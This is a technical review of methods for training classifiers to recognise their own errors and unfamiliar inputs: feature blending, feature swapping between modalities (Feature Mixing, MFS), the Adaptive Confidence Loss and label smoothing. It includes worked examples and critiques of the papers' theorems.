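3. Blend their features as λ × first + (1 − λ) × second, with λ drawn from Beta(α, α), and blend their labels with the same λ.
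4. Run the blended features through the remaining layers.
5. Compute the loss and update all the weights, including those before the blending layer.

Verma and colleagues noticed that ordinary networks assign high confidence almost everywhere in the space of hidden features, even far from any training image. Training on the blended labels makes the network less confident between classes.

Updating the earlier layers lets the network rearrange its embeddings. Blending one cat with one dog may produce a point labelled 50% cat, while a different pair produces nearly the same point labelled 95% cat. The network can't match both labels, so moving the embeddings to remove such conflicts lowers the loss. As a result, the embeddings of each class vary in fewer directions. On MNIST, Verma and colleagues measured each class's variation outside its main direction as the sum of all singular values except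 the largest. This sum was 78.7 with ordinary training, 66.9 with pixel blending and 41.0 with Manifold Mixup.

Manifold Mixup also made classifiers more accurate. A ResNet-18 variant misclassified 24.0% of CIFAR-100 test images after ordinary training, 22.1% with pixel-level Mixup and 20.3% with Manifold Mixup. These figures don't measure how well the classifier ranks its errors. In RegMixup's experiments, described above, pixel-level Mixup raised accuracy but made outliers harder to detect.

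*PatchUp* (Faramarzi, Amini and colleagues, 2020) exchanges blocks of features between two images. In the middle layers of a convolutional network, features form grids that keep the layout of the image, so a block of neighbouring features describes one region of it. PatchUp chooses random positions in the grid, marks a square around each, and replaces the marked features of one image with those of the other. A softer version blends the marked features instead of replacing them.

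With full replacement, the label depends on the share of features that moved. If 70% of a cat's features stay and 30% come from a dog, the soft label is 0.7 cat and 0.3 dog. This version cut the error on CIFAR-100 from 24.6% to 19.1% with a ResNet-18 variant, compared with 21.4% for Manifold Mixup in the same experiment. Like MFS, PatchUp moves contiguous blocks, but it has no reject class, and its purpose was to improve accuracy.

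*Learning Placeholders for Open-Set Recognition* (Zhou, Ye and Zhan, 2021) proposes PROSER, a method for classifiers that must identify known classes and reject unknown ones. PROSER adds a reject class, an output for "unknown", to a trained classifier and then fine-tunes the network in two ways.

First, it blends the middle-layer features of two images from different classes and labels the result entirely as unknown. It forms the pairs by shuffling the current batch and skips any from the same class, so this adds almost no training time.

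PROSER also trains the extra output to rank second on ordinary images. For a photograph of a cat, the loss removes the "cat" output and rewards the network for scoring "unknown" highest among the rest, so "unknown" should rank below "cat" but above "dog". When an unfamiliar animal fits no known class, "unknown" should rank first, so the output acts as a threshold that adapts to each image.

PROSER blends hidden features rather than pixels because a pixel blend of two classes can happen to look like a third. Labelling that blend as unknown would teach the network to reject members of the third class. Hidden features, unlike pixels, also change during training, so the encoder can adjust the blends. But PROSER labels every blend as fully unknown, whatever the mixing ratio λ, so a blend that is 95% cat gets the same label as an even blend of cat and dog. OpenMix and MFS use soft labels, which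 can distinguish the two cases.

NP-Mix extends blending to several modalities. Dong, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *MultiOOD*, introduced it with a benchmark of more than 85,000 video clips from five action-recognition datasets. Most of their experiments combine video with optical flow, which records how each part of the picture moves from frame to frame. NP-Mix makes an outlier in five steps:

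1. Join the video and flow embeddings of each clip into one vector.
2. Average the vectors of each class to get a prototype for that class.
3. For a given class, find the N classes with the nearest prototypes and pick one of them at random.
4. Take a random clip from each of the two classes and blend their vectors with a weight λ from Beta(α, α), where α is above 1 so that most blends fall well between the two classes.
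5. Split the blend back into a video part and a flow part, and pass each to a classifier for that modality.

Training then raises the entropy of both classifiers' outputs and pushes the two outputs apart. Dong and colleagues added the second goal because they found that modalities disagree more on unfamiliar inputs. On HMDB51, a set of clips from films and YouTube, they added up the absolute differences between the video and flow classifiers' probabilities. The total, which can range from 0 to 2, averaged 0.63 on known actions and 1.42 on unknown ones. Their training method, Agree-to-Disagree (A2D), widens this gap by pushing the two classifiers' probabilities apart on every class except the true one.

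NP-Mix uses the same mixing weight for video and flow, so a blend that is 60% running in the video part is also 60% running in the flow part. It therefore adds no mismatch between the modalities to the embedding. Feature Mixing and MFS are designed to create that mismatch directly.

### Exchanging features between modalities

Liu, Dong and colleagues designed Feature Mixing for OOD detection. It takes the two embeddings of one training example and a fixed number N:

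1. Choose N positions at random in the first embedding and, independently, N positions in the second.
2. Copy both embeddings.
3. Write the chosen features of the second embedding into the chosen positions of the first copy, and the chosen features of the first into the chosen positions of the second copy.
4. Join the two copies and pass them to the classifier.
5. Add γ × Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ to the ordinary loss, where pᵢ are the classifier's probabilities for the swapped example.

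The sum in the last step is the negative entropy, so reducing the loss raises the entropy and pushes the output towards the uniform distribution. Feature Mixing therefore teaches the network the same response as outlier exposure does, but without an auxiliary dataset.

MFS keeps the idea of a swap and changes most of the details. Liu and colleagues introduced it in their 2026 paper on Adaptive Confidence Regularization (ACR), and designed it for errors on known classes:

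1. Draw the number of features to swap, n_swap, uniformly between n_min and n_max.
2. Set λ = n_swap / n_max.
3. Choose a random starting position in each embedding.
4. Copy both embeddings, and exchange the blocks of n_swap consecutive features that begin at those positions.
5. Join the two copies and give them the soft label (1 − λ) × true class + λ × reject class.
6. Compute the cross-entropy between this label and the classifier's output.

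| | Feature Mixing | MFS |
|---|---|---|
| Made for | inputs from unknown classes | errors on known classes |
| Features exchanged | scattered at random | one contiguous block per modality |
| Size of the swap | fixed | random |
| Target | high entropy over the known classes | part true class, part reject class |

The difference in target matters most for failure detection, where outlier exposure had already failed with a uniform target. A clip of someone running still shows someone running after a small swap, so the MFS label leaves part of the probability on "running".

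### A swap on twelve numbers

Suppose a clip has a video embedding of (1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6) and a flow embedding of (11, 12, 13, 14, 15, 16). These consecutive whole numbers make the swap easy to follow, though real features don't look like this.

For Feature Mixing, suppose N = 2 and the randomly chosen positions are 2 and 5 in the video embedding and 3 and 6 in the flow embedding. For MFS, suppose n_swap = 2 and the blocks start at position 2 in the video embedding and position 4 in the flow embedding.

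| | Video | Flow |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 11, 12, 13, 14, 15, 16 |
| Feature Mixing | 1, **13**, 3, 4, **16**, 6 | 11, 12, **2**, 14, 15, **5** |
| MFS | 1, **14, 15**, 4, 5, 6 | 11, 12, 13, **2, 3**, 16 |

Both methods keep all twelve numbers and move four of them. If n_max is 4, λ is 2/4 = 0.5, and the MFS label is half "running" and half reject. Feature Mixing would push the output towards equal probabilities for all known actions, regardless of N.

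With three modalities, MFS passes the blocks round in a circle. Add an audio embedding of (21, 22, 23, 24, 25, 26) with a block that starts at position 1. The video block moves into the flow embedding, the flow block into the audio embedding and the audio block into the video embedding:

| | Video | Flow | Audio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 11, 12, 13, 14, 15, 16 | 21, 22, 23, 24, 25, 26 |
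| After the swap | 1, **21, 22**, 4, 5, 6 | 11, 12, 13, **2, 3**, 16 | **14, 15**, 23, 24, 25, 26 |

The label follows the same rule as before, with λ = n_swap / n_max.

### How much time swapping saves

Liu, Dong and colleagues timed Feature Mixing against three other ways of making outliers from embeddings. One of them, VOS, models the distribution of each class's features and samples outliers from its low-probability regions. For the classification test, they generated 2,048 outliers of 4,352 numbers each. For the segmentation test, in which the network labels every point of a scene, they generated a 256 × 352 grid of outliers of 48 numbers each.

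| Method | Classification (seconds) | Segmentation (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Feature Mixing | 0.058 | 0.013 |
| Mixup on embeddings | 0.038 | 0.019 |
| NP-Mix | 0.545 | 4.81 |
| VOS | 152.05 | 61.49 |

Liu and colleagues report speedups of 10 and 370 times over NP-Mix. Mixup takes as little compute as Feature Mixing and is slightly faster for classification, but they found it performed poorly at OOD segmentation.

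The speedup hardly matters for classification. Training on video and flow uses batches of 16 clips, and at the measured rate NP-Mix would need about 4 milliseconds to make 16 outliers. The speedup matters more for segmentation, which requires an outlier for every position in the scene. Over 50 epochs of training, NP-Mix's nearly five extra seconds per grid would add up quickly, compared with 0.013 seconds for the faster method. The table has no entry for MFS, but copying one block per modality should take no longer than copying scattered features.

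### How the label compares with the size of the swap

In ACR's experiments, n_min is 32 and n_max is 256. The Feature Mixing paper gives a total of 4,352 features for video and flow, and ACR uses the same type of encoder for both. A swap changes n_swap features in each embedding, or 2 × n_swap of the 4,352.

| n_swap | Features changed | Share of all features | True class | Reject class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
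| 32 | 64 | 1.5% | 0.875 | 0.125 |
| 128 | 256 | 5.9% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 144 (average) | 288 | 6.6% | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| 256 | 512 | 11.8% | 0 | 1 |

The largest swap replaces only 12% of the features, but its label puts all the weight on the reject class. About 57% of swaps involve more than 128 features, and their labels give the reject class more weight than the true class. PatchUp's rule sets the label by the share of features swapped, so even the largest swap would give the reject class a weight of only 0.12.

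So λ measures the size of a swap relative to the largest one allowed, not how doubtful the example is. The same swap of 128 features puts a weight of 1, 0.5 or 0.25 on the reject class when n_max is 128, 256 or 512, and Liu and colleagues tried all three settings. The order of the labels is easier to defend than their exact values. In a two-dimensional projection of the embeddings, small swaps were close to the ordinary clips and larger ones were further away, so it makes sense to give larger swaps more weight on the reject class.

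The classifier predicted the same class before and after the swap in 99.2% of cases, and its confidence fell by only 0.1 on average. Liu and colleagues take this as evidence that a swap preserves the meaning of the clip. But it also means that most of these synthetic failures aren't failures, because if the classifier gets a running clip right, it will almost always get the swapped version right too. Yet the average label gives "running" a probability of only 0.44.

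If the network had learned those labels, its confidence would have fallen by about half, so the small drop is hard to explain. The figure may come from a network that never trained on swaps, or from confidence computed without the reject class. The network may also have only partly learned the labels.

MFS's examples, like OpenMix's blends, can be useful even if they don't fool the network. The hope is that the network learns to lower its confidence whenever evidence is mixed, and that this carries over to real errors. Experiments on real errors are needed to test whether it does.

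### Does a swap resemble a real conflict?

Liu and colleagues argue that many errors of multimodal classifiers come from conflicting modalities, such as sound and picture that are out of sync, and that swapping features trains the network to check whether the modalities agree. They don't expect MFS to imitate every kind of failure.

Swapped features do not conflict in quite that way, because the final layer has a separate weight for each position. When feature 17 of the video embedding moves to position 300 of the flow embedding, the layer weights it as flow feature 300, which may describe something unrelated. A real conflict would be more like a normal video embedding of someone walking paired with a normal flow embedding of someone running. Combining the video of one clip with the flow of another would imitate this more closely, but it would then be unclear which class should get the remaining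 probability.

The swapped examples may also be too easy to recognise. If video features tend to be larger than flow features, the network could learn to reject swaps because a few values are the wrong size, without comparing the modalities. Hendrycks and colleagues saw this kind of shortcut when their network memorised the pattern of the noise they had added to training images. MFS swaps a random number of features, which makes the shortcut harder to use because a swap of 32 features leaves far fewer out-of-place values than a swap of 256.

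Contiguous blocks are also a less natural choice for ACR than they sound, because its embeddings are flat vectors, where neighbouring positions generally don't correspond to neighbouring moments or places. Liu and colleagues justify the choice by noting that real failures are usually local, such as a few seconds of missing audio or a blurred region of the video. That reasoning fits PatchUp better, since a block of neighbouring features there does correspond to a region of the picture. In ACR, reordering the features, and the final layer's weights with them, would leave every prediction unchanged but would turn a contiguous block into a scattered one. Liu and colleagues report that contiguous swaps work better than scattered ones, but locality is probably not the reason. The two methods also differ in the size of their swaps.

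### When combining modalities lowers confidence

ACR consists of MFS and a penalty based on how confidence changes when a network combines its modalities. In ACR, as in MultiOOD, a fused classifier makes the actual prediction from the joined embeddings, while a separate classifier for each modality makes its own prediction.

Liu and colleagues say that a clip shows confidence degradation if the fused classifier's MSP is lower than that of at least one single-modality classifier. For example, if the video classifier is 90% confident, the flow classifier 60% and the fused classifier 70%, the clip shows degradation because adding flow to the video has lowered the confidence. The definition compares only the highest probabilities, so the classifiers don't have to predict the same class.

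On all four datasets they tested, degradation was more common among wrong predictions than among right ones:

| Dataset | Clips | Actions | Extra degradation among errors (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HMDB51 | 6,766 | 51 | 32.4 |
| EPIC-Kitchens (one participant) | 4,871 | 8 | 23.1 |
| HAC | 3,381 | 7 | 52.4 |
| Kinetics-600 (subset) | 24,981 | 100 | 22.0 |

EPIC-Kitchens contains kitchen scenes filmed from the cook's point of view, and HAC shows humans, animals and cartoon characters performing the same actions. The gap is largest on HAC, which is also the smallest dataset.

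Liu and colleagues attribute this to modalities often conflicting on clips that the network gets wrong, which lowers the fused confidence. When the modalities agree, combining them should maintain or raise confidence. Part of the association between degradation and errors would arise anyway, because fused confidence tends to be lower on errors, and a single modality's confidence can easily exceed 0.5 but hardly 0.99. The gaps therefore don't show that degradation reveals anything that the fused MSP misses. Testing that would require comparing right and wrong predictions with similar fused confidence.

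*Calibrating Multimodal Learning* (2023) started from a closely related principle, that a network should not become more confident when it loses one of its inputs. In its tests, confidence rose for a large portion of samples when one modality was removed, and it proposed a penalty to discourage this. ACR instead compares the fused classifier's confidence with that of single-modality classifiers trained alongside it.

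### The Adaptive Confidence Loss

ACR penalises degradation during training with the Adaptive Confidence Loss. For M modalities with single-modality confidences conf₁, …, conf_M and a fused confidence conf, it is

L_acl = (1/M) Σₖ max(0, confₖ − conf)

In the example above, the video confidence exceeds the fused confidence by 0.2 and the flow confidence does not exceed it, so the loss is (0.2 + 0)/2 = 0.1. If an audio classifier with a confidence of 85% were added and the fused confidence stayed at 70%, the loss would be (0.2 + 0 + 0.15)/3 ≈ 0.117. The loss is zero whenever the fused classifier is at least as confident as every modality alone.

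Training a model to avoid degradation could hide errors, because degradation is a warning sign and the easiest way to remove it would be to raise the fused confidence, even when the prediction is wrong. Liu and colleagues argue that the ordinary cross-entropy prevents this. If the fused prediction is wrong, raising its confidence increases the cross-entropy, so it is easier to reduce the total loss by making the overconfident single modality less confident. If the fused prediction is right, both losses favour higher fused confidence.

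Their measurements fit this account. The table gives average confidence without the Adaptive Confidence Loss and then with it. Each of the last three columns covers the named classifier's wrong predictions.

| Dataset | Fused, right | Fused, wrong | Video only, wrong | Flow only, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMDB51 | 0.95 → 0.96 | 0.80 → 0.63 | 0.77 → 0.46 | 0.48 → 0.41 |
| EPIC-Kitchens | 0.91 → 0.93 | 0.73 → 0.69 | 0.70 → 0.66 | 0.67 → 0.63 |
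| HAC | 0.94 → 0.96 | 0.74 → 0.62 | 0.73 → 0.50 | 0.65 → 0.48 |
| Kinetics-600 | 0.92 → 0.93 | 0.64 → 0.57 | 0.62 → 0.53 | 0.34 → 0.31 |

The gap in average fused confidence between right and wrong predictions grew from 0.15 to 0.33 on HMDB51, but only from 0.18 to 0.24 on EPIC-Kitchens. A wider gap usually helps to separate errors from correct predictions, but the ranking also depends on how much the two groups' confidence scores overlap.

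One weakness of the explanation is that the Adaptive Confidence Loss never uses the true class. If the video classifier correctly predicts "running" with 90% confidence and the fused classifier wrongly predicts "walking" with 70%, the loss pushes confidence in the right answer down and confidence in the wrong answer up. Cross-entropy opposes both changes, so the result depends on which loss is stronger for that clip.

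It also relies on the network making mistakes during training, because cross-entropy holds the fused confidence down only when the network is wrong. The ConfidNet experiments showed that training errors are scarce. Single-modality classifiers may reduce this problem, because each receives only part of a clip and will often make more errors than the fused classifier. The training data can therefore contain many clips on which one modality is confidently wrong but the fused prediction is right. On those clips, lowering that modality's confidence and raising the fused confidence are both improvements.

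### The full training loss and the final score

ACR adds its two parts to the ordinary loss:

L_total = L_cls + L_outlier + λ_acl × L_acl

L_cls is the cross-entropy on the original clips, and L_outlier is the cross-entropy on the swapped ones. The weight λ_acl, which is unrelated to the λ in the soft label, is 2.0 in the main experiments, so the third term adds 0.2 to the loss for the clip with a penalty of 0.1. Liu and colleagues start from video and flow encoders pretrained on Kinetics-400, a large collection of action clips. They train for 50 epochs on a single graphics card and keep the version that does best on validation data.

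At test time, ACR swaps no features and doesn't need the single-modality classifiers. As in OpenMix, the confidence is the probability of the most likely original class. A deployed ACR network therefore needs about as much compute as an ordinary network with MSP, and only training takes more.

Liu and colleagues' formula takes the maximum over the original classes but doesn't specify whether the softmax includes the reject class, which makes a large difference to the confidence. Suppose a network has learned the soft label for λ = 0.5 perfectly, so it gives a swapped running clip a probability of 0.5 for "running" and 0.5 for reject. If the softmax includes the reject class, the confidence is 0.5. If the reject logit is dropped before the softmax, "running" is the only class left with any probability, so the confidence is 1.

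## What the mathematics shows about soft labels and swapped features

OpenMix and MFS both use soft labels that split probability between the true class and a reject class. Calculus shows which output minimizes the loss for such a label, and whether that output leads to low confidence at test time.

### The output that a soft label rewards

Let q₁, …, q_K be the soft label, where K = C + 1 includes the reject class, and let p₁, …, p_K be the softmax probabilities. The cross-entropy is −Σ qₖ ln pₖ. Since ln pₖ = zₖ − ln Σ exp(zⱼ) and the qₖ sum to 1, it equals

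−Σ qₖ zₖ + ln Σ exp(zⱼ)

The derivative of the second part with respect to zₖ is pₖ, so the slope of the loss is

∂loss/∂zₖ = pₖ − qₖ

This is the "probability minus target" rule from the OpenMix example. All the slopes are zero only when the output equals the label, and because the loss is convex in the logits, that point is the minimum. With MFS's label, a perfect fit therefore gives the true class a probability of 1 − λ and the reject class λ. (OpenMix uses λ for the weight on the true class, so there the two are reversed.)

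Training on a hard label keeps raising the true class's logit without limit, while training on a soft label stops at a finite gap between the logits of the true class and the reject class. At λ = 0.25, for example, the true logit should exceed the reject logit by ln(0.75/0.25) ≈ 1.10.

The network can only fit every label perfectly if it can tell the examples apart. Suppose that ordinary clips have density f(x) near some embedding x, swapped clips have density g(x), and the swapped clips there have an average reject weight of λ̄. ACR weights the two cross-entropies equally, so the best single output is the average of all the labels, and its reject probability is

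λ̄ g(x) / (f(x) + g(x))

If swapped and ordinary clips are equally common and λ̄ is 0.5, the reject probability is 0.25. If ordinary clips are nine times as common, it is 0.05. A real error therefore gets a high reject probability only if its embedding lies where swapped clips are common compared with ordinary ones.

### Keeping or dropping the reject output

The previous section gave an example of this choice for λ = 0.5. In general, a perfect fit gives the true class a confidence of 1 − λ if the softmax includes the reject output. Dropping that output divides each remaining probability by 1 − λ, so the true class gets a confidence of 1, whatever the size of the swap.

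The table compares the two scores on three made-up outputs:

| Clip | Running | Walking | Reject | Confidence, reject kept | Confidence, reject dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.97 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Ambiguous | 0.70 | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Swapped, λ = 0.5 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 |

The swapped clip correctly ranks last when the score includes the reject output, but ranks first when the score leaves it out. The soft label gives "walking" a target of 0, so training on swapped clips always lowers the "walking" logit and makes the network more certain that "running" is the right choice among the known actions. A network scored without the reject output could still get better at detecting failures, but only because the extra training had improved its embeddings or its logits for the known classes.

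The two papers leave it unclear which score their code computes. Zhu and colleagues' formula suggests that OpenMix keeps the reject output in the softmax. In the ACR paper, Liu and colleagues define a classifier with C outputs but train it on labels with C + 1 entries, so their formula could include the reject output or leave it out. They also explain that the soft label lowers the true class's probability from 1 to 1 − λ and so keeps confidence on swapped clips below that on normal ones. This explanation holds only if the softmax includes the reject output. Neither paper mentions renormalisation.

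### Why uniform targets raise the wrong classes

Outlier exposure has no reject output, so it doesn't have this problem. Its target is 1/C for every class, so the slope is pₖ − 1/C. Suppose an auxiliary image looks somewhat like a cat and gets probabilities of 0.85 for cat, 0.10 for dog and 0.05 for truck. The slopes are 0.52, −0.23 and −0.28, so training lowers the cat logit and raises the dog and truck logits. With a reject class, the targets for dog and truck would be 0, so training would lower both logits.

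Real cats share features with the auxiliary image, so the network also becomes less confident that they are cats. Lower confidence doesn't harm failure detection if the ranking of predictions by confidence stays the same, so a uniform target does harm only if it lowers confidence more on correct predictions than on wrong ones.

Zhu and colleagues' results suggest that outlier exposure makes classifiers worse at detecting their own errors. With a wide residual network on CIFAR-10, it raised FPR95 from 30.2% to 38.8%, although AUROC barely changed. On CIFAR-100, AUROC fell from 88.5% to 86.4%.

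They explain this by the way outlier exposure compresses the embeddings. They measure compression with a ratio they call feature space uniformity:

average distance between embeddings of the same class / average distance between class centres

If embeddings of the same class are 2 units apart on average and the class centres are 10 units apart, the ratio of within-class to between-class distance is 0.2. Moving the centres to 20 units apart lowers it to 0.1. A low ratio means tight, widely separated clusters, which leave empty space where embeddings of unfamiliar objects can fall. But a cat misclassified as a dog already has an embedding close to those of dogs. Tightening the dog cluster can pull the cat in too, making it indistinguishable from a real dog.

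In Zhu and colleagues' experiments, outlier exposure lowered the ratio and OpenMix raised it. But they also argue that too high a ratio is harmful, because it spreads out the correct predictions as well. They don't say in advance where the best value lies, so their account could fit almost any result. Their evidence also comes from comparing methods that differ in many other ways. A stronger test would change the ratio directly and keep the rest of the training the same.

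### What label smoothing does to the ranking

Zhu and colleagues compare the effect of outlier exposure to that of label smoothing, a common technique that spreads a small share α of each training label evenly over all the classes. With ten classes and α = 0.1, the label for a cat becomes 0.91 for cat and 0.01 for each other class. Xia, Laurent and colleagues (2024) explain in *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification* how label smoothing can spoil the ranking even when it improves accuracy.

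A network that fitted the smoothed labels perfectly would rank its predictions exactly as before, because smoothing shrinks all the top probabilities by the same rule. Xia and colleagues therefore look at what happens when the network fits some images better than others. Let πₖ be the true probability of class k for a given kind of image. The slope with ordinary labels is pₖ − πₖ, and with smoothed labels it is pₖ − (1 − α)πₖ − α/C. The difference is

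α(πₖ − 1/C)

Smoothing therefore lowers each logit in proportion to πₖ, the true probability of its class. For the predicted class, πₖ is the probability that the prediction is right, so smoothing lowers the top logit most when the network is probably right.

For example, take two images with the same MSP, with α = 0.1 and ten classes. The network is probably right about image A and probably wrong about image B:

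| | True probability, predicted class | True probability, closest rival | Extra push down, predicted class | Extra push down, rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.08 | 0 |
| Image B | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.03 | 0.05 |

Compared with ordinary training, smoothing reduces the predicted class's lead over its rival by 0.08 on image A and increases it by 0.02 on image B. The likely error ends up with higher confidence than the likely correct prediction.

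This describes the push at one moment in training, so experiments are needed to show the effect on the finished network. Xia and colleagues trained networks from scratch on ImageNet and on Cityscapes, a set of street scenes in which the network labels every pixel. They varied only α and avoided Mixup because it also changes the labels. Smoothing consistently worsened the ranking, and more smoothing worsened it more. With the threshold set to allow only 1% errors among accepted ImageNet predictions, the smoothed networks accepted almost no predictions.

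They also tested networks on a mixture of 40,000 ImageNet photographs and 50,889 sketches of the same classes. The networks had trained only on photographs, so they fitted the sketches less well. The table covers the 10% of images on which each network was most confident:

| α | Errors on photographs | Errors on sketches | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 94 | 74 | 1.8% |
| 0.1 | 174 | 296 | 5.2% |
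| 0.2 | 225 | 549 | 8.5% |
| 0.3 | 258 | 647 | 10.0% |

Errors on sketches rose almost ninefold, while errors on photographs less than tripled. This matches the explanation's prediction that smoothing does the most harm where the network fits the data badly.

Logit normalisation, a score computed after training, can undo much of the damage without retraining. In the smoothed ResNet-50, wrong predictions had higher top logits than correct ones with the same MSP, so the size of the logits still helped to distinguish errors. Logit normalisation uses this by dividing the top logit by the Euclidean length of the logit vector. The logits (4, 3, 1) and (9, 8, 6) have the same MSP, but their normalised scores are 0.78 and 0.67. Xia and colleagues also subtract the mean logit first, which would remove the difference in this example but had little effect in their experiments, where the mean was already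 close to zero. Logit normalisation greatly improved the smoothed networks and barely changed the ordinary ones.

The derivation doesn't apply directly to outlier exposure, OpenMix or ACR, because all three keep hard labels on ordinary training images. It applies most closely to a variant of OpenMix in which Zhu and colleagues replaced the reject class's share of the label with a uniform distribution. This variant, which amounts to label smoothing on the blended images, did worse than MSP.

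### Where blended images land

A reject class helps with real errors only if the synthetic failures resemble them. In a theorem about OpenMix, Zhu and colleagues model a class as a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution and the blends as two copies of it, shifted one standard deviation in opposite directions. Half of the training data comes from the original distribution and half from the blends. Under the theorem, this mixture has a higher density than the original distribution everywhere beyond 1.5 standard deviations from the centre, measured along the direction of the shift.

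The result is correct. In one dimension, the density two standard deviations out rises from 0.054 to 0.089. But the theorem assumes that the data is shifted outwards, and any such shift puts more examples in the outskirts. The theorem doesn't involve labels, a second class or a classifier, so it can't show that the network's errors lie there too.

### The two Feature Mixing theorems

Liu and colleagues prove two theorems about Feature Mixing. One is that swapped embeddings lie in low-likelihood regions of the ordinary distribution. The other is that they don't stray too far from the originals:

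distance moved ≤ √(2N) × δ

Here N is the number of features taken from each modality, and δ is the largest difference between any feature of the first modality and any feature of the second. The bound follows because a swap changes 2N features, each by at most δ. In the earlier example with twelve numbers, Feature Mixing changed four features by 11 each, a distance of √4 × 11 = 22. The largest possible difference was 16 − 1 = 15, so the bound was √4 × 15 = 30.

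Liu and colleagues conclude that a swap preserves the meaning of the input because N is much smaller than the number of features, but N isn't always that small in their experiments. For segmentation they set N to 10, which changes 20 of the 48 numbers at each position. For video and flow they set it to 512, which changes 1,024 of 4,352. A bound on distance also can't show that the meaning is preserved without a measure of the distance between classes.

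The low-likelihood theorem uses the squared Mahalanobis distance. For a vector x from a distribution with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, this is

D²(x) = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

With independent features, D² is the sum of each feature's squared distance from its mean, measured in standard deviations. Its average over ordinary embeddings is n, the number of features. If the embeddings are Gaussian, their density is proportional to exp(−D²/2), so a larger distance means a lower likelihood. Liu and colleagues aim to show that a swap raises the average above n.

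Their proof has a gap. It assumes "without loss of generality" that the covariance matrix Σ is diagonal, meaning the features are uncorrelated. The usual justification is that rotating the axes can make any covariance matrix diagonal. But a swap exchanges features along the original axes, so it is no longer a swap after the rotation.

Two features with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation 0.6 illustrate the problem. Swapping them leaves their joint distribution unchanged, so the average of D² stays at 2. Rotating the axes gives two uncorrelated features with variances 1.6 and 0.4. The proof treats the swap as exchanging these variances, which gives an average D² of 1.6/0.4 + 0.4/1.6 = 4.25.

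### Repairing the proof

The theorem survives in a slightly different form. For a fixed choice of positions, a swap only reorders the entries of the embedding, so it multiplies the embedding by a permutation matrix P. The swapped embedding has mean Pμ and covariance PΣPᵀ, and its average squared distance is

E[D²] = tr(Σ⁻¹PΣPᵀ) + (Pμ − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (Pμ − μ)

where tr, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The second term can't be negative. For the first, von Neumann's trace inequality gives

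tr(Σ⁻¹PΣPᵀ) ≥ n

because PΣPᵀ has the same eigenvalues as Σ. The inequality puts the trace at or above the sum obtained by pairing the largest eigenvalues of one matrix with the smallest of the other. Here each pair is an eigenvalue of Σ and its own reciprocal, so every product is 1 and the sum is n.

A more elementary argument uses the matrix Σ^(−1/2)PΣPᵀΣ^(−1/2), which has the same trace, positive eigenvalues and a determinant of 1. Its eigenvalues therefore multiply to 1, and positive numbers whose product is 1 have an average of at least 1.

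So no swap can lower the average squared distance, and the average stays at n only if the swap leaves both the mean and the covariance unchanged. This result requires no assumption about correlations, and the features need not form a contiguous block. It also covers MFS, including the circular version for three modalities, because those swaps are permutations too.

For example, take two independent features with means of 2 and 0 and variances of 1 and 4. Before the swap, the average of D² is 2. After the swap, the first position holds the feature with mean 0 and variance 4, which contributes (4 + 2²)/1 = 8. The second position holds the feature with mean 2 and variance 1, which contributes (1 + 2²)/4 = 1.25, so the new average is 9.25.

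### Unusual embeddings and real errors

Even the repaired theorem is only about averages, and an individual swap can still make an unusual embedding look typical. In the same example, the embedding (0, 2) has a squared distance of 5. Swapping its features gives (2, 0), which is the mean and has a distance of 0.

The distance also treats all the data as one cloud, but a classifier's embeddings usually form a cluster for each class. The overall mean may lie in an empty region between clusters, and a point far from the mean may lie in the middle of a cluster. A larger average distance therefore doesn't guarantee that swapped embeddings fall outside every cluster.

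In the 9.25 example, the increase comes entirely from features that have the wrong mean or variance for their new position. A network could recognise swaps this way without comparing the modalities, which was the concern in the previous section. If all the features had mean 0, variance 1 and no correlations, a swap would leave the distribution unchanged and the network could not detect it.

Broken correlations can also raise the distance. Suppose two video features have a correlation of 0.8, two flow features are uncorrelated with anything, and all four have mean 0 and variance 1. Swapping one video feature with one flow feature raises the average from 4 to 7.56, although every value still has a normal size for its position. But the broken correlation is between two video features, so the network could still detect the swap without checking whether video and flow agree.

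Most importantly, the theorem doesn't show that real errors lie where the swapped embeddings do. Liu and colleagues designed Feature Mixing for inputs from unknown classes, which are expected to differ from the training data. A misclassified clip of someone running is an ordinary clip from a known class, so it belongs to the population whose average distance is n. Its embedding might be typical but lie on the wrong side of a decision boundary. The formula for the reject probability implies that training on swaps would then do little to lower the classifier's confidence.

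### Fano's inequality and the network's confidence

The ACR paper also gives a theoretical argument that confidence degradation is associated with errors. It starts from a correct result in information theory: adding a modality to the input X can't increase H(Y | X), the conditional entropy of the label Y given X. This entropy measures, in bits, how uncertain the label remains on average once X is known. Liu and colleagues conclude that a network that becomes less confident when it receives an additional modality is behaving inconsistently with theory.

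They then use Fano's inequality, which sets a minimum error rate for any classifier:

error rate ≥ (H(Y | X) − 1) / log₂(number of classes)

Liu and colleagues argue that lower confidence corresponds to higher entropy, and so to a higher minimum error rate. With the 51 actions of HMDB51, an entropy of 2 bits would mean an error rate of at least 18%.

The entropy H(Y | X) in Fano's inequality, however, depends on how well the video and flow determine the action, not on what a particular network outputs. Training the network differently can change its confidence on every clip without changing this entropy or the minimum error rate. The inequality also gives no useful bound when the entropy is 1 bit or less.

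The first step has a different problem. More information reduces uncertainty on average, but it can increase it on a particular clip. Suppose there are two equally common actions. The video points to the right one 90% of the time and the flow 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. A classifier that knows these rates and combines the evidence perfectly gives:

| | Share of clips | Fused confidence | Error rate |
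|---|---|---|---|
| Video and flow agree | 74% | 0.973 | 2.7% |
| Video and flow disagree | 26% | 0.692 | 30.8% |

When the two disagree, this ideal classifier follows the video, but its confidence falls from the video's 0.9 to 0.692. This drop meets Liu and colleagues' definition of confidence degradation, but it is the right response to conflicting evidence.

Adding flow to the video also helps catch errors. It doesn't improve accuracy, because the fused classifier makes the same predictions as the video-only classifier. But the video-only classifier has a confidence of 0.9 on every clip, which gives an AUROC of 0.5, while the fused classifier has an AUROC of 0.80. The gain comes entirely from the fused classifier's lower confidence on clips where the modalities disagree.

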